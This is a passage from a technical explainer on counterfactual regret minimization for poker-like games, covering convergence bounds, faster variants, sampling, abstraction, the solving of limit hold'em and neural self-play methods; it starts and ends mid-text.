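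Burch found that in Kuhn poker, the exploitability of the average strategy fell roughly in proportion to T^(−0.80), where T is the number of iterations, and that of the latest strategy roughly in proportion to T^(−0.25). Running ten times as many iterations therefore divides the average strategy's exploitability by about 6 and the latest strategy's by less than 2. Burch updated one player at a time in these runs, so each player responded to the other's newest strategy. When he updated both players at once in Leduc hold'em, a larger test game with 936 information sets, the exponents were −0.52 for the average strategy and −0.02 for the latest strategy, which was barely improving.

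The weighting by the player's own reach has a simple interpretation. The average strategy plays like someone who picks one of the T past strategies at random before the hand and follows it to the end. If that person arrives at a later decision, she is more likely to be following a strategy that often leads there. Consider player one with the queen after she has checked and player two has bet. In the first three iterations she checks the queen with probability 1/2, 0 and 1/4, and would call with probability 1/2, 1 and 1. The weighted average calling rate is

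(1/2 × 1/2 + 0 × 1 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/2 + 0 + 1/4) = 2/3

A plain average of the three calling rates is 5/6, because it weights the second strategy the same as the others even though that strategy never checks a queen.

### Why small local regrets are enough

CFR tries to lower regret at each information set separately, but an equilibrium requires that no change to the whole strategy would help. Zinkevich and colleagues connected the two by proving that a player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at her information sets:

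overall regret ≤ Σ max(0, R(I))

Here R(I) is the largest regret for any action at I, and overall regret is the gain from the best fixed strategy for the entire game.

For example, in the first iteration both players choose at random, and hands in which player one holds the king contribute 3/8 of a chip to her average result. If she always checked the king and then called any bet, they would contribute 1/2, a gain of 1/8. We can make this change in two steps. Always checking, while still calling only half the time, loses 1/8. Always calling as well then gains 1/4. These changes, −1/8 and 1/4, are the local regrets for checking and for calling, and they add up to the total gain of 1/8.

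The split works because counterfactual values leave out the player's own probability of reaching the information set. The new plan always checks, so the gain from calling should count in full, however often the old strategy checked. Likewise, in any game with perfect recall, a plan's total gain is the sum of the local regrets for its actions at the information sets it can reach. Replacing each of these regrets with the largest at its information set, and adding the positive regrets at sets the plan never reaches, can only increase the sum. This gives an upper bound, which can be loose. For the king it is 1/8 + 1/4 = 3/8, three times the best plan's gain.

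The proof works backwards from the last decisions. It needs perfect recall so that two different actions at one of a player's information sets never lead to the same later information set of that player. The absent-minded driver breaks this condition, because driving past the first exit brings him back to the same information set. His decision there affects how often he faces it again, so its regret no longer adds up in this way.

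Combining the theorem with the limit on regret matching gives the bound for CFR. After T iterations, player i's average overall regret is at most

Δ × |Iᵢ| × √|Aᵢ| / √T

where |Iᵢ| is the number of her information sets and |Aᵢ| the largest number of actions at any of them. Halving the guaranteed regret takes four times as many iterations. For a fixed number of iterations, the bound grows in proportion to the number of information sets.

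### From low regret to equilibrium

Suppose that after T iterations neither player has an average overall regret above e. Let U be player one's average winnings per iteration. Low regret for player one means that no fixed strategy s₁ would have won her more than U + e on average against the strategies player two actually used. Playing against each of those in turn gives the same average result as playing against player two's average strategy σ̄₂, so

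u₁(s₁, σ̄₂) ≤ U + e for every s₁

In a zero-sum game, player two's average winnings are −U. Her low regret means that no fixed strategy s₂ would have held player one more than e below U:

u₁(σ̄₁, s₂) ≥ U − e for every s₂

The inequality also holds when s₂ is player two's average strategy, so player one gets at least U − e when both players use their average strategies. By the first inequality, she could get at most U + e with any other strategy. She can therefore gain at most 2e by switching, and the same argument applies to player two. This makes the pair of average strategies a 2e-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2e by changing only their own strategy.

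This argument uses the zero-sum property to turn player two's regret into a minimum payoff for player one. In games that are not zero-sum, low regret leads to weaker kinds of equilibrium. With three or more players, the argument fails even if the game is zero-sum.

### What the bound says about Kuhn poker

In Kuhn poker the payoffs run from −2 to +2, so Δ is 4, and each player has six information sets with two actions. The bound on each player's average regret is therefore

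4 × 6 × √2 / √T ≈ 33.9 / √T

The two players' best responses together can win at most twice that. Rawat reports this sum for an actual run of CFR.

Zinkevich and colleagues also derived a tighter bound for poker, using the fact that a player holds only one hand at a time. In Kuhn poker each card has probability 1/3, so the range of counterfactual values at each information set is at most a third of Δ, and the bound shrinks by the same factor.

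| Iterations | General bound on the sum | Poker bound on the sum | Measured by Rawat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.79 | 2.26 | 0.0466 |
| 500 | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.0244 |
| 1,000 | 2.15 | 0.72 | 0.0130 |
| 2,000 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 0.0090 |

The sum is 11/12, or about 0.92, for the uniform strategies at the start. Even after 2,000 iterations, the general bound allows a worse result than choosing at random. The general bound guarantees a sum below 0.01 only after about 46 million iterations, and the poker bound only after about 5 million. Rawat's program brought the sum below 0.01 in 930 iterations.

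Part of the gap comes from adding up the positive regrets at all information sets. Another part comes from the guarantee for regret matching, which has to hold even if an adversary picks the payoffs each round to maximise regret. In CFR, the payoffs come from another learner whose strategy is also stabilising. Burch's improved bound for two-player limit Texas hold'em is at least 26,000 times smaller than the previous best, but it still takes more than 7,700 iterations to become tighter for player one than the trivial bound given by the size of the stakes.

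The bound proves that CFR works and shows roughly how the computation it needs grows with the size of the game, but it is a poor guide to when to stop. Burch recommends measuring exploitability periodically and stopping once it is low enough. Computing an exact best response, where feasible, takes about as much work as one iteration.

### What the program needs, and how it goes wrong

Plain CFR needs a complete description of the game: the legal actions in every situation, the probability of every chance move, the payoff of every ending, and which situations belong to the same information set. The players must also have perfect recall. CFR doesn't need records of human games, a model of the opponent or a way to judge unfinished positions. But if the payoffs are wrong, as with the player who hates being bluffed, it converges to an equilibrium of a different game from the one being played.

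Kuhn poker is a good first test because its solution is known. With the procedure above, the average of the two players' best-response winnings should be 11/24 for the uniform strategies and 5/16 for the average strategies after two iterations. Player two's calling rate with the queen and bluffing rate with the jack should both approach 1/3, and player one's average result should approach −1/18. Player one's probabilities can differ between correct programs because she has a family of equilibrium strategies. Rawat's exploitability curve wobbles as the average strategy moves along this family, so small bumps are not a sign of a mistake.

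Several common errors leave their mark on the exploitability curve.

| Mistake | What the curve tends to do |
|---|---|
| Measuring the latest strategy instead of the average | Falls slowly with large swings, or stops falling |
| Averaging strategies without the player's own reach | Falls at first, then may level off above zero |
| Including the player's own reach in the regrets | May level off, because information sets the player avoids stop learning |
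| Leaving the opponent's reach out of the regrets | Levels off early, well above zero |
| Giving one player's payoffs the wrong sign | Stays high or rises |
| Letting the best responder see hidden cards during the test | Levels off above zero even for a perfect strategy |

Rawat's survey includes an example of a missing reach weight in a different algorithm, fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the opponent's average past play. Rawat's version treated the opponent's possible cards as equally likely whatever the opponent had done. Its exploitability was 0.32 after 100 iterations and 0.33 after 2,000, while CFR's fell to 0.009. When exploitability levels off this early, a wrong weight is a more likely cause than too little computing time.

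The error in the last row of the table is in the test, which repeats the strategy fusion described in the previous section. When player one uses the equilibrium strategy in which she never opens the betting, a proper best response wins 1/18 of a chip per hand. A responder who can see her card wins 2/9, so the test would give an exploitability of 1/6 when the true value is zero.

Some mistakes don't show up in Kuhn poker. All six deals are equally likely, so leaving out the chance probabilities scales every regret by the same factor and doesn't change the strategy. In a game whose chance outcomes aren't equally likely, the same program would compute wrong strategies. Neller and Lanctot's teaching code reverses the sign of the payoff after every move, which works because the players always alternate but would fail in a game where one player can act twice in a row.

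Their code also updates each information set immediately after visiting it. This is safe because each of their iterations uses a single random deal, in which no information set comes up twice. If the code is changed to go through all deals in one iteration, the updates must wait until every deal has been processed. Otherwise, player two may play her queen one way against the jack and another way against the king. Burch's general version stores the new values temporarily for this reason.

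### The first results in poker

Before CFR, the standard tool was linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints. An equilibrium strategy maximises a player's worst-case result, and researchers had expressed this problem as a linear program whose size grows with the game tree instead of the number of complete plans. According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024), the error of linear programming shrinks exponentially with the number of steps T, while CFR's shrinks as 1/√T, but CFR can handle much larger games.

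One reason to use CFR rather than linear programming for large games is that it needs less memory. CFR stores two numbers for each action at each information set, whereas Burch estimates that a linear program needs roughly the product of the two players' totals. He also compared worst-case running times for full limit hold'em. The bound on the number of operations needed to come within a thousandth of a big blind (the larger of the two forced opening bets) of equilibrium is about 5 × 10³¹ for CFR and more than 10⁴⁶ for linear programming. Both figures are probably far too high, and neither calculation would be practical, but the gap shows how much faster the number of operations grows for linear programming. Linear programming remains a reasonable choice for small games, or where a user needs many digits of accuracy.

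Zinkevich and colleagues tested CFR on this form of hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and four rounds of betting. The full game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states and 3 × 10¹⁴ information sets, too many to store, so they solved smaller versions that treat similar hands as identical. CFR solved a version with 1.6 × 10¹² states, whereas linear programming had solved versions with around 10⁷ and iterative methods published shortly before CFR had solved versions with 10¹⁰. To save time, they dealt one random combination of hands in each iteration and updated only the 18,496 states that were possible with it.

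The table gives the results Zinkevich and colleagues reported for four versions of the game. Exploitability is in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the bet size in the first two rounds. A player who always folds loses 750 millibets per hand.

| Groups of hands per round | Exploitability within the smaller game | Computing time | Iterations | States in the smaller game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
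| 5 | 3.4 | 33 hours | 100 million | 6.45 billion |
| 6 | 3.1 | 75 hours | 200 million | 27.7 billion |
| 8 | 2.7 | 261 hours | 750 million | 276 billion |
| 10 | 2.2 | 326 hours on four processors | 2 billion | 1,646 billion |

In the largest version, exploitability was below 13 millibets after 200 million iterations, when the program had visited each state fewer than 2.5 times on average. The number of iterations needed for a given accuracy grew in proportion to the number of information sets, while the general bound grows with the square of that number.

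Solving larger versions also made the programs stronger in the full game. The ten-group program beat the eight-, six- and five-group programs by 6, 14 and 20 millibets per hand, in matches long enough to detect a difference of 2 millibets per hand. It also beat PsOpti4, the stronger half of the program that had won the 2006 computer poker competition, by 55 millibets per hand, and S2298, an equilibrium program computed with an earlier iterative method, by 36. The eight-group program beat all four entrants in one of that competition's two events, by an average of 385 millibets per hand, while S2298 averaged 336 against the same opponents.

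The exploitability of 2.2 millibets holds only against opponents who also treat the grouped hands as identical. An opponent in the full game can use differences between hands that the program ignores. Zinkevich and colleagues could not compute how much such an opponent would win, so they judged the program's strength in the full game by its matches against other programs.

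## Making the computation fit: faster variants, sampling and abstraction

Plain CFR needs too much time and memory to solve a game as large as full limit hold'em. Since 2007, researchers have found update rules that need fewer iterations, and ways to skip parts of the tree or process many parts at once. These methods solve the original game. Abstraction instead replaces the game with a smaller one, whose solution may be a poor strategy for the original one.

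### Update rules that forget

Oskari Tammelin's CFR+ changes CFR in three ways. It resets negative regrets to zero after every iteration, so the stored total for an action becomes

Q(a) ← max(0, Q(a) + r(a))

where r(a) is the regret from the latest iteration. It updates the players in turn instead of both at once. It also gives iteration t a weight of t in the average strategy, which reduces the influence of poor early strategies.

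Burch uses a choice between left and right to show why resetting regrets helps. Left earns 1 and right loses 1 for 1,000 rounds, and then the payoffs swap for another 1,000. Ordinary regret matching chooses left from the second round on, and by the swap its total regret for right is −1,999. That total then rises by only 2 per round, so the player keeps choosing left and losing until the end. If negative totals are reset to zero, one bad round after the swap raises the total for right to 2, against 1 for left. The player then chooses right with probability 2/3 in the next round and with certainty after that.

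In self-play, payoffs shift like this whenever the opponent's strategy changes. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) proved that the new rule limits regret even against a plan that switches actions a fixed number of times. Ordinary regret matching has no such guarantee, and in the example it finishes 2,001 points behind the plan that switches once.

The worst-case bound for CFR+ is twice as large as CFR's, but CFR+ is usually much faster in practice. In Leduc hold'em, Burch found that ten times as many iterations cut the average strategy's exploitability by a factor of about 5 with CFR and 33 with CFR+. In Kuhn poker, the two algorithms improved at almost the same rate. The three changes that turn CFR into CFR+ depend on each other. When Burch updated both players at once in Leduc, CFR+ lost most of its advantage, and weighting later iterations more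 heavily made plain CFR worse.

Discounted CFR, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm introduced in 2019, gradually shrinks old regrets. After iteration t it multiplies positive totals by t^α/(t^α + 1) and negative totals by t^β/(t^β + 1), usually with α = 1.5 and β = 0. A positive regret from the first iteration, when the opponent was still playing at random, eventually shrinks to about 11% of its original size, while later ones keep nearly all of theirs. Negative totals halve after every iteration, so a total of −100 shrinks to about −0.1 in ten iterations if nothing is added to it. With these settings, alternating updates and averaging weights of t², discounted CFR consistently beat CFR+ in Brown and Sandholm's tests, as Kim and Sandholm note in *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026).

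Predictive CFR+ adds a guess of the next iteration's regrets to its running totals before choosing a strategy, usually assuming they will match the latest ones. Suppose the totals are 3 for calling and 2 for folding after the latest iteration added −1 to calling and +1 to folding. CFR+ would call with probability 3/5. Predictive CFR+ adds the same change again, giving 2 and 3, so it calls with probability 2/5. It then discards the guess and adds the actual regrets to the original totals. Reacting one step earlier dampens the swings that occur when two learners keep adjusting to each other. Kim and Sandholm describe it as the best performer in most applications.

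| Variant | Stored regrets | Basis for the next strategy | Weight of iteration t in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | Sum of all regrets | Positive totals | 1 |
| CFR+ | Sum, with negative totals reset to 0 | Totals | t |
| Discounted CFR | Sum, with old regrets shrinking | Positive totals | t² |
| Predictive CFR+ | As in CFR+ | Totals plus predicted regrets | Usually t² |

As in plain CFR, every variant also multiplies the averaging weight by the player's own reach probability.

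### Using the latest strategy instead of the average

With CFR+, a program can sometimes use its latest strategy instead of the average. It then doesn't need to store the average, which takes as much memory as the regrets. In full limit hold'em, Burch found that the latest strategy's exploitability fell about as fast as the average's, roughly in proportion to T^(−1.5). In Leduc, however, the latest strategy's exploitability fell only in proportion to T^(−0.31).

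Prediction can help a great deal. Burch tested a closely related method, optimistic regret matching+, in Kuhn poker, and after 125 iterations its latest strategy was within 10⁻¹⁶ of equilibrium, though he had no proof for this version. Ren, Sun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* that the optimistic methods with proofs often need steps so small that they converge slowly, and that larger steps can make them perform worse in games such as Leduc.

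Ren and colleagues instead change the payoffs. An action gets a bonus when its current probability is below its probability in a reference strategy, and a penalty when it is above. This pulls the learner towards the reference and stops it from cycling, and the program moves the reference closer to equilibrium as training proceeds. They proved that the latest strategy converges in two-player zero-sum games where players must choose every action with at least some small probability. The proof is asymptotic, so it doesn't show how many iterations are needed.

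### An update rule written by a language model

People designed all these rules by trial and error. Li, Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind automated the process in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026). Their system, AlphaEvolve, started with the code for CFR+ and repeatedly had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro edit it. The model could change how the program accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy and averages the strategies. AlphaEvolve scored each new version by how exploitable its strategy was after 1,000 iterations on four training games, and favoured the better versions for further editing.

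The result was volatility-adaptive discounted CFR (VAD-CFR). Li and colleagues compared it with seven existing variants on the four training games and 14 test games. It had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games and ranked in the top three on the other three. They then removed one component at a time. The table converts the average scores from these tests into typical increases in exploitability.

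| Component removed | Training games | Test games |
|---|---|---|
| Late start to averaging | 180,000 times higher | 100 times higher |
| Different discounts for positive and negative regrets | 16,000 times higher | 12 times higher |
| Prediction | 11 million times higher | 8 times higher |
| Extra weight on new positive regrets | 9 times higher | 1.6 times higher |
| Adjustment to how much regrets fluctuate | 7 times higher | 1.07 times higher |

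The last two components mostly fitted the algorithm to its training games. Li and colleagues therefore built a simpler version, warm-started optimistic predictive CFR (WOP-CFR), around the other three. It ignores the first 500 iterations when averaging and gives later ones a weight of t². It discounts positive regrets with α = 1.5 and negative ones with β = −0.1, and it chooses actions in proportion to

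max(0, d × R(a) + r(a) / (1 + t/100))^1.5

where R(a) is the total regret, d its discount and r(a) the latest regret. WOP-CFR had the lowest exploitability on 14 of the 18 games when compared with the same existing variants. On the test games its exploitability was typically about 24% lower than VAD-CFR's, though on the training games it was about six times higher.

Li and colleagues describe the discount on negative regrets as almost instant forgetting, but with β = −0.1 the multiplier only falls from 1/2 to about 1/3 over 1,000 iterations, and Discounted CFR already uses 1/2. The ablation replaced β = −0.1 with 1.5, so it shows that negative regrets should fade faster than positive ones, but it did not test whether −0.1 is better than 0. The late start to averaging is also tied to the length of the test, since a run that stops before iteration 500 has no average strategy. The new algorithms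 come from a single evolutionary run and have no convergence proof, and the largest game tested had about 350,000 information sets.

### Sampling part of the tree

Monte Carlo CFR updates a random part of the game tree in each iteration. In Kuhn poker, for example, a program can deal one of the six pairs of cards at random and visit four decision points instead of 24. It divides each result by the probability of sampling it, which keeps the regrets right on average. A common version, external sampling, also samples the opponent's moves but tries every action of the player whose regrets it is updating.

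Sampling makes the regret estimates noisy. In the first iteration of Kuhn poker, when both players choose at random, player two's true regret for folding a queen to a bet is −1/12. If the program samples one deal, the regret is −3/4 when player two has the queen and player one the jack, +1/4 when player two has the queen and player one the king, and 0 in the four deals where player two has another card. Over the six deals, these values average to the true regret of −1/12, but no single sample is close to it.

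This noise interferes with CFR+. If the program resets negative values to zero after each sample, the average for folding becomes (1/4)/6 = +1/24, so folding looks attractive even though its true regret is negative. Burch reports that he and his colleagues tried and failed to build a sampling version of CFR+ that beat ordinary Monte Carlo CFR. An iteration that updates only a small part of the tree also loses most of the benefit of alternating between players.

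Sampling still makes sense when one full pass through the tree would take too long, as in Zinkevich and colleagues' poker experiments. But rarely sampled endings slow learning. The bound on regret is proportional to 1/δ, where δ is the smallest probability of sampling any ending in an iteration.

### Pruning

Pruning skips work that cannot affect the current iteration. If the opponent's strategy never leads to some part of the tree, the player's counterfactual values there are zero and her regrets do not change, so the program can skip those updates without losing accuracy.

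A program can also use a player's own regrets to skip an action for a while. If an action has a regret of −40 and one iteration can add at most 4, its regret cannot become positive for at least ten iterations. The program can ignore what follows that action until then, as long as it later accounts for the missed updates. CFR+ allows less skipping because it resets negative regrets to zero instead of letting them accumulate.

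*Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Li and Huang, 2026) reports that pruning often speeds up CFR by as much as a hundredfold. Li and Huang's program prunes before the first iteration. It uses several neural networks to estimate a range of values for each action, and removes an action if the top of its range is below the bottom of another action's range. This works only if the ranges contain the true values.

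### Running CFR in parallel

Graphics processors (GPUs) can do thousands of simple calculations at once, but CFR works through the game tree one step at a time. Kim and Sandholm rewrote CFR as operations on large matrices that are mostly zeros, so a GPU can process all decisions at the same depth together. They compared their program with the C++ version of CFR in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's library for games research.

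| Game | Nodes in the tree | Speed of the GPU version |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 58 | 360 times slower |
| Leduc poker | 9,400 | 1.9 times slower |
| Liar's dice | 290,000 | 1.5 times faster |
| Small battleship | 2.3 million | 210 times faster |
| Medium battleship | 15 million | 1,200 times faster |
| Large battleship | 52 million | 4,100 times faster |

In small games, starting each GPU operation takes more time than the GPU saves. The largest speedup also depends on the program used for comparison, which ran on a CPU. Li and Huang say that the GPU method is much slower than the best single-threaded CFR software and does not support pruning.

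Li and Huang's program solves part of a game during play. It divides the work among five processor threads and uses a GPU to estimate the values of unfinished positions. After the first betting round of no-limit hold'em, on a tree with over a billion histories, each iteration takes 47 to 54 milliseconds, so the program can run about 100 iterations in five seconds. This is 3.3 to 3.4 times faster than running it on one thread. In a smaller test on the final betting round, its strategy was about one-seventh as exploitable as the one the open-source solver PokerRL found in the same time.

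Memory can be a tighter limit than speed. In *Solving Pasur Using GPU-Accelerated Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Baghal (2025) ran discounted CFR without sampling on trees averaging over a billion nodes, using a computer with 32 GB of main memory and 10 GB of GPU memory. Pasur is a card game with six rounds, and Baghal worked backwards from the last one, keeping only the current round on the GPU. Solving rounds separately would be risky in poker, where private cards carry over from one betting round to the next, but Pasur players use up their hands in every round.

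### Grouping hands and bets

Some abstraction doesn't make the resulting strategy any worse. Before any shared cards appear, an ace and king of hearts has the same value as an ace and king of spades, so a program can treat them as the same hand. In limit hold'em, merging equivalent hands like these reduces the number of information sets from 3.19 × 10¹⁴ to 1.38 × 10¹³.

Lossy abstraction goes further and groups hands that are only similar. In Li and Huang's program, an iteration after the first three shared cards took 54 milliseconds with only lossless grouping, 36 with 169 groups and 19 with 50. Some programs also discard the record of which group a hand belonged to in earlier rounds, which frees memory for finer groups in the current one. The abstract game then lacks perfect recall, so CFR's standard guarantee no longer applies.

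In no-limit poker, players can bet almost any amount, so a program also has to choose a few bet sizes to consider. When Li and Huang allowed three raise sizes instead of two, the number of information sets in their largest tree rose from about 980,000 to 2 million.

A real opponent may choose a bet size that the program has left out. A pure bluff of x pots risks x to win 1, so it breaks even if the program calls with probability 1/(1 + x). Suppose the program has learned to call half-pot bets two times in three and pot-sized bets half the time. If it rounds a bet of 0.8 pots to the nearest size in its model, a full pot, it calls half the time, and each bluff earns the opponent an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1 pots.

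A better method is to choose between the two nearest known sizes, A and B, at random. The pseudo-harmonic mapping treats the bet as the smaller size, A, with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

For a bet of 0.8 pots this is 1/3. The program then calls with probability 1/3 × 2/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 5/9, which equals 1/(1 + 0.8), so the bluff no longer makes a profit. Even with this mapping, the program still continues the hand with a strategy designed for a different pot size. Re-solving the rest of the hand during play avoids this problem.

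### Why a finer grouping can be worse

Smaller groups can make a strategy more exploitable, although one would expect them to improve it. Suppose a program holds a good or a bad hand, and its opponent holds a strong or a weak one, with all four combinations equally likely. The program can bet or check, and checking ends the hand with no gain or loss. If the opponent folds to a bet, the program wins 1. If the opponent calls, the program wins 4 with a good hand against a weak one and loses 3 otherwise.

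The first abstraction groups each player's two hands together. A bet that the opponent always calls loses 1.25 on average, so the program always checks. Always checking is also optimal in the real game, so its exploitability is zero.

If the program can now distinguish its good hands from its bad ones, but the opponent's hands remain grouped, the simulated opponent still has to treat its strong and weak hands alike. Against a good hand, it loses 0.5 on average by calling and 1 by folding, so it calls. The program therefore learns to bet every good hand. A real opponent calls with strong hands and folds weak ones, so the program loses 1 on average on each of these bets. Half the program's hands are good, so its exploitability rises from 0 to 0.5 per hand.

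The extra detail helped the program exploit a weakness that only the simulated opponent had. One remedy is to group only the program's hands and let the simulated opponent distinguish every hand. Finer groups then cannot increase the exploitability of an optimal solution, because the simulated opponent is as capable as a real one. A variant called CFR-BR does this by having the opponent play a best response in the full game, which takes more computation.

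Something similar happened in competition poker. The University of Alberta's 2009 program, Hyperborean, used a much finer abstraction that its designers solved in separate pieces. It did better than its predecessor in matches against a nearly perfect player, but solving the pieces separately, a method with no guarantee on exploitability, made it more exploitable.

### Solving limit hold'em

*Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015) applied CFR+ to the full two-player game without lossy abstraction. Its program, Cepheus, grouped only equivalent hands, which loses no information. This left 1.38 × 10¹³ information sets, over 300 times more than the largest version solved before.

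Storing the regrets and an average strategy in the usual way would have taken 262 terabytes. The team cut this to 10.9 terabytes by compressing the numbers and using the latest strategy instead of an average. They divided the game into 110,565 parts and spread these over 199 computers, while another computer handled the start of the game. Each computer loaded its parts from disk one at a time, updated them and saved them. The team ran 1,579 iterations in 68.5 days, at about an hour each, using 900 years of processor time.

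A best-responding opponent would win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand from Cepheus. To decide whether this was low enough, the team imagined someone playing 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years, or about 61 million hands. The winnings from one hand have a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds. At 95% confidence, the smallest advantage this player could detect is therefore

1.64 × 5 / √61,000,000 ≈ 0.00105 big blinds per hand

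Cepheus is just below this limit, so the team called the game "essentially weakly solved". "Weakly" means that the strategy achieves the value of the game from the start, though it may not be optimal in every situation. The computation also proved that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

Using the latest strategy worked for Cepheus, but Burch later warned that it could be disastrously slower than averaging in other games. In his tests, it did relatively well only in larger games.

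### Choosing a variant

The table applies to two-player zero-sum games with perfect recall. The right choice depends mainly on how long one pass through the tree takes and whether the regrets fit in memory.

| Situation | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|
| A small game, such as Leduc | CFR+ or predictive CFR+ on an ordinary processor |
| A small game that needs a very precise answer | Linear programming, or an optimistic method whose latest strategy is converging quickly |
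| Millions of nodes, with enough memory for full passes | Discounted or predictive CFR+, on a GPU if one is available |
| An experiment with a fixed number of iterations | WOP-CFR is worth testing, with the start of averaging adjusted to the length of the run |
| A tree too large for repeated full passes | Monte Carlo CFR with ordinary regret matching |
| Many clearly bad actions | A variant that keeps negative regrets, combined with pruning |
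| Too many information sets to store | Lossless grouping first, then lossy abstraction, neural networks or solving during play |

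## Learning a strategy by self-play with neural networks

When a game has too many information sets to store a strategy for each one in a table, a program can use a neural network instead. The network takes what a player has seen as input and outputs a probability for each action. Training at one information set also changes the network's play at similar ones it has never visited. The network usually trains by self-play, playing repeatedly against copies of itself and adjusting to the results.

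Many of these programs use a policy gradient method. The program plays a batch of games and estimates each chosen action's advantage, which is how much better the action did than the strategy's average at that point. It then adjusts the network to make actions with positive advantages more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used version, limits how much one update can change the probability of any action. It usually adds an entropy bonus, a small reward for spreading probability over several actions. These methods are model-free, meaning that the program only has to play the game and see the results, whereas plain CFR needs the full game tree.

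### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors against itself, throwing rock 40% of the time and paper and scissors 30% each. Against this mixture, rock earns 0 points on average, paper +0.1 and scissors −0.1. A simple learning rule multiplies each probability by e^(payoff) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new mixture is about 40% rock, 33% paper and 27% scissors. An opponent who always throws paper wins 0.1 points per round on average against the old mixture and 0.128 against the new one.

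The same thing happens from any starting point except equal thirds. The three payoffs always add up to zero, so the multiplication doesn't change the product of the three probabilities. The rescaling divides each number by a total above 1, which makes the product smaller. The product is largest at equal thirds, so every step moves the probabilities further from equilibrium. The program shifts towards paper, then scissors, then rock, and eventually plays one gesture almost every time for long stretches.

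Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) note in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that plain policy gradients generally cycle, diverge or behave chaotically in games with hidden information. Some methods that learn only the value of each action can't randomize between actions, so they are as exploitable as possible in rock-paper-scissors.

CFR deals with cycling by returning the average of its strategies. Computing this average is harder with networks, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their strategies, and storing every past network takes a lot of memory.

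### Learning from past strategies

In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each new strategy is a best response to the average of the past ones. If the first strategy is to always play rock, the next is to always play paper. Paper is also the best response to an even mix of the two, so the average becomes one-third rock and two-thirds paper. Against that average, scissors does as well as paper. The average keeps moving around an equal mix of rock, paper and scissors, but each new strategy changes it less.

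Neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), from 2016, uses two networks per player. One learns a best response by reinforcement learning, and the other learns to imitate the average of the player's past best responses.

Fictitious play can converge slowly even with exact best responses. Rudolph and colleagues ran it for 512 iterations on a version of noughts and crosses with hidden moves, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The resulting strategy still had an exploitability of 0.287, compared with 0.016 for plain CFR and 0.0005 for CFR+.

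Double oracle keeps a population of strategies for each player. It finds an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may only choose from their populations, then adds a best response to that equilibrium, chosen from all the strategies in the full game. In rock-paper-scissors, a population containing only rock gains paper and then scissors, at which point it contains every strategy. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) uses reinforcement learning to find approximate best responses. *Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) places AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that trained a league of agents against each other, in the same family of methods.

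These methods work well when a few strategies are enough to represent good play. But in the worst case, the population has to include every deterministic plan, and adding each one requires solving a separate reinforcement learning problem. A best response to the current population may also add little that is useful in the full game. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) therefore uses information from the full game to choose which strategies to add, and comes substantially closer to equilibrium than earlier PSRO variants for the same amount of play.

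### Training a network to predict regrets

Deep CFR, from 2019, replaces CFR's table of regrets with a network. *Local Updates, Global Learning (LUGL)* (2026) describes its loop:

1. Sample parts of the game tree, choosing actions by regret matching on the network's predicted regrets.
2. Store the new regrets in a buffer that keeps a random selection from all iterations so far.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the buffer.

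The network learns to predict average regrets instead of totals, which is enough because regret matching depends only on their proportions. A second buffer stores the strategies, and a final network learns their average from it.

Deep CFR normally uses external sampling, so it needs a simulator that can return to earlier positions and try other actions. A model-free version follows only one line of play at a time, so it may divide by very small sampling probabilities. If a player has made 20 decisions and sampled each action with probability 1/2, the program multiplies the result by about a million, and a network learns poorly from numbers that vary this much.

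DREAM (2020) reduces the noise by also learning to predict results. Suppose it samples an action with probability 0.1, predicts a payoff of 0.5 and gets 0.6. Plain sampling would estimate the action's value as 0.6/0.1 = 6. DREAM scales up only the error in its prediction, giving 0.5 + 0.1/0.1 = 1.5. ESCHER (2023) uses the predicted values directly, which avoids the division. But it chooses the learning player's actions uniformly at random, so it may rarely visit the situations that matter.

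*Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies the faster update rules from the previous section to neural CFR. Each iteration trains a network to predict the sum of the latest advantages and the previous network's output, after setting negative values in that output to zero and discounting the rest. Training therefore needs only samples from the current iteration. Advantages, unlike counterfactual regrets, leave out the opponent's reach probability, which can differ by orders of magnitude between information sets.

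In most of the eight test games, the two new versions converged faster than NFSP, a model-free Deep CFR, DREAM and two policy gradient methods from 2018. Xu and colleagues then trained four neural CFR methods on flop hold'em, a larger poker game, and had each play 20,000 matches against five rule-based programs. The new versions won 11.6 and 11.3 chips on average, while DREAM lost 2.0 and Deep CFR lost 7.8. The comparison did not include PPO or ESCHER.

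### Pulling the strategy towards a reference

Another remedy is to pull the strategy towards a reference, as Ren and colleagues did with regret minimisation, so that no average is necessary. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced in 2022, chooses the next strategy π at an information set to maximise

Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

Here q(a) is the estimated value of action a, πₜ is the current strategy and ρ is a reference strategy called the magnet. KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) ln(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from ρ, and is zero when they are the same. The first term favours actions that earn more. The second pulls the strategy towards the magnet with strength α. The third keeps it close to the current strategy, and a larger η allows bigger steps.

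The solution is

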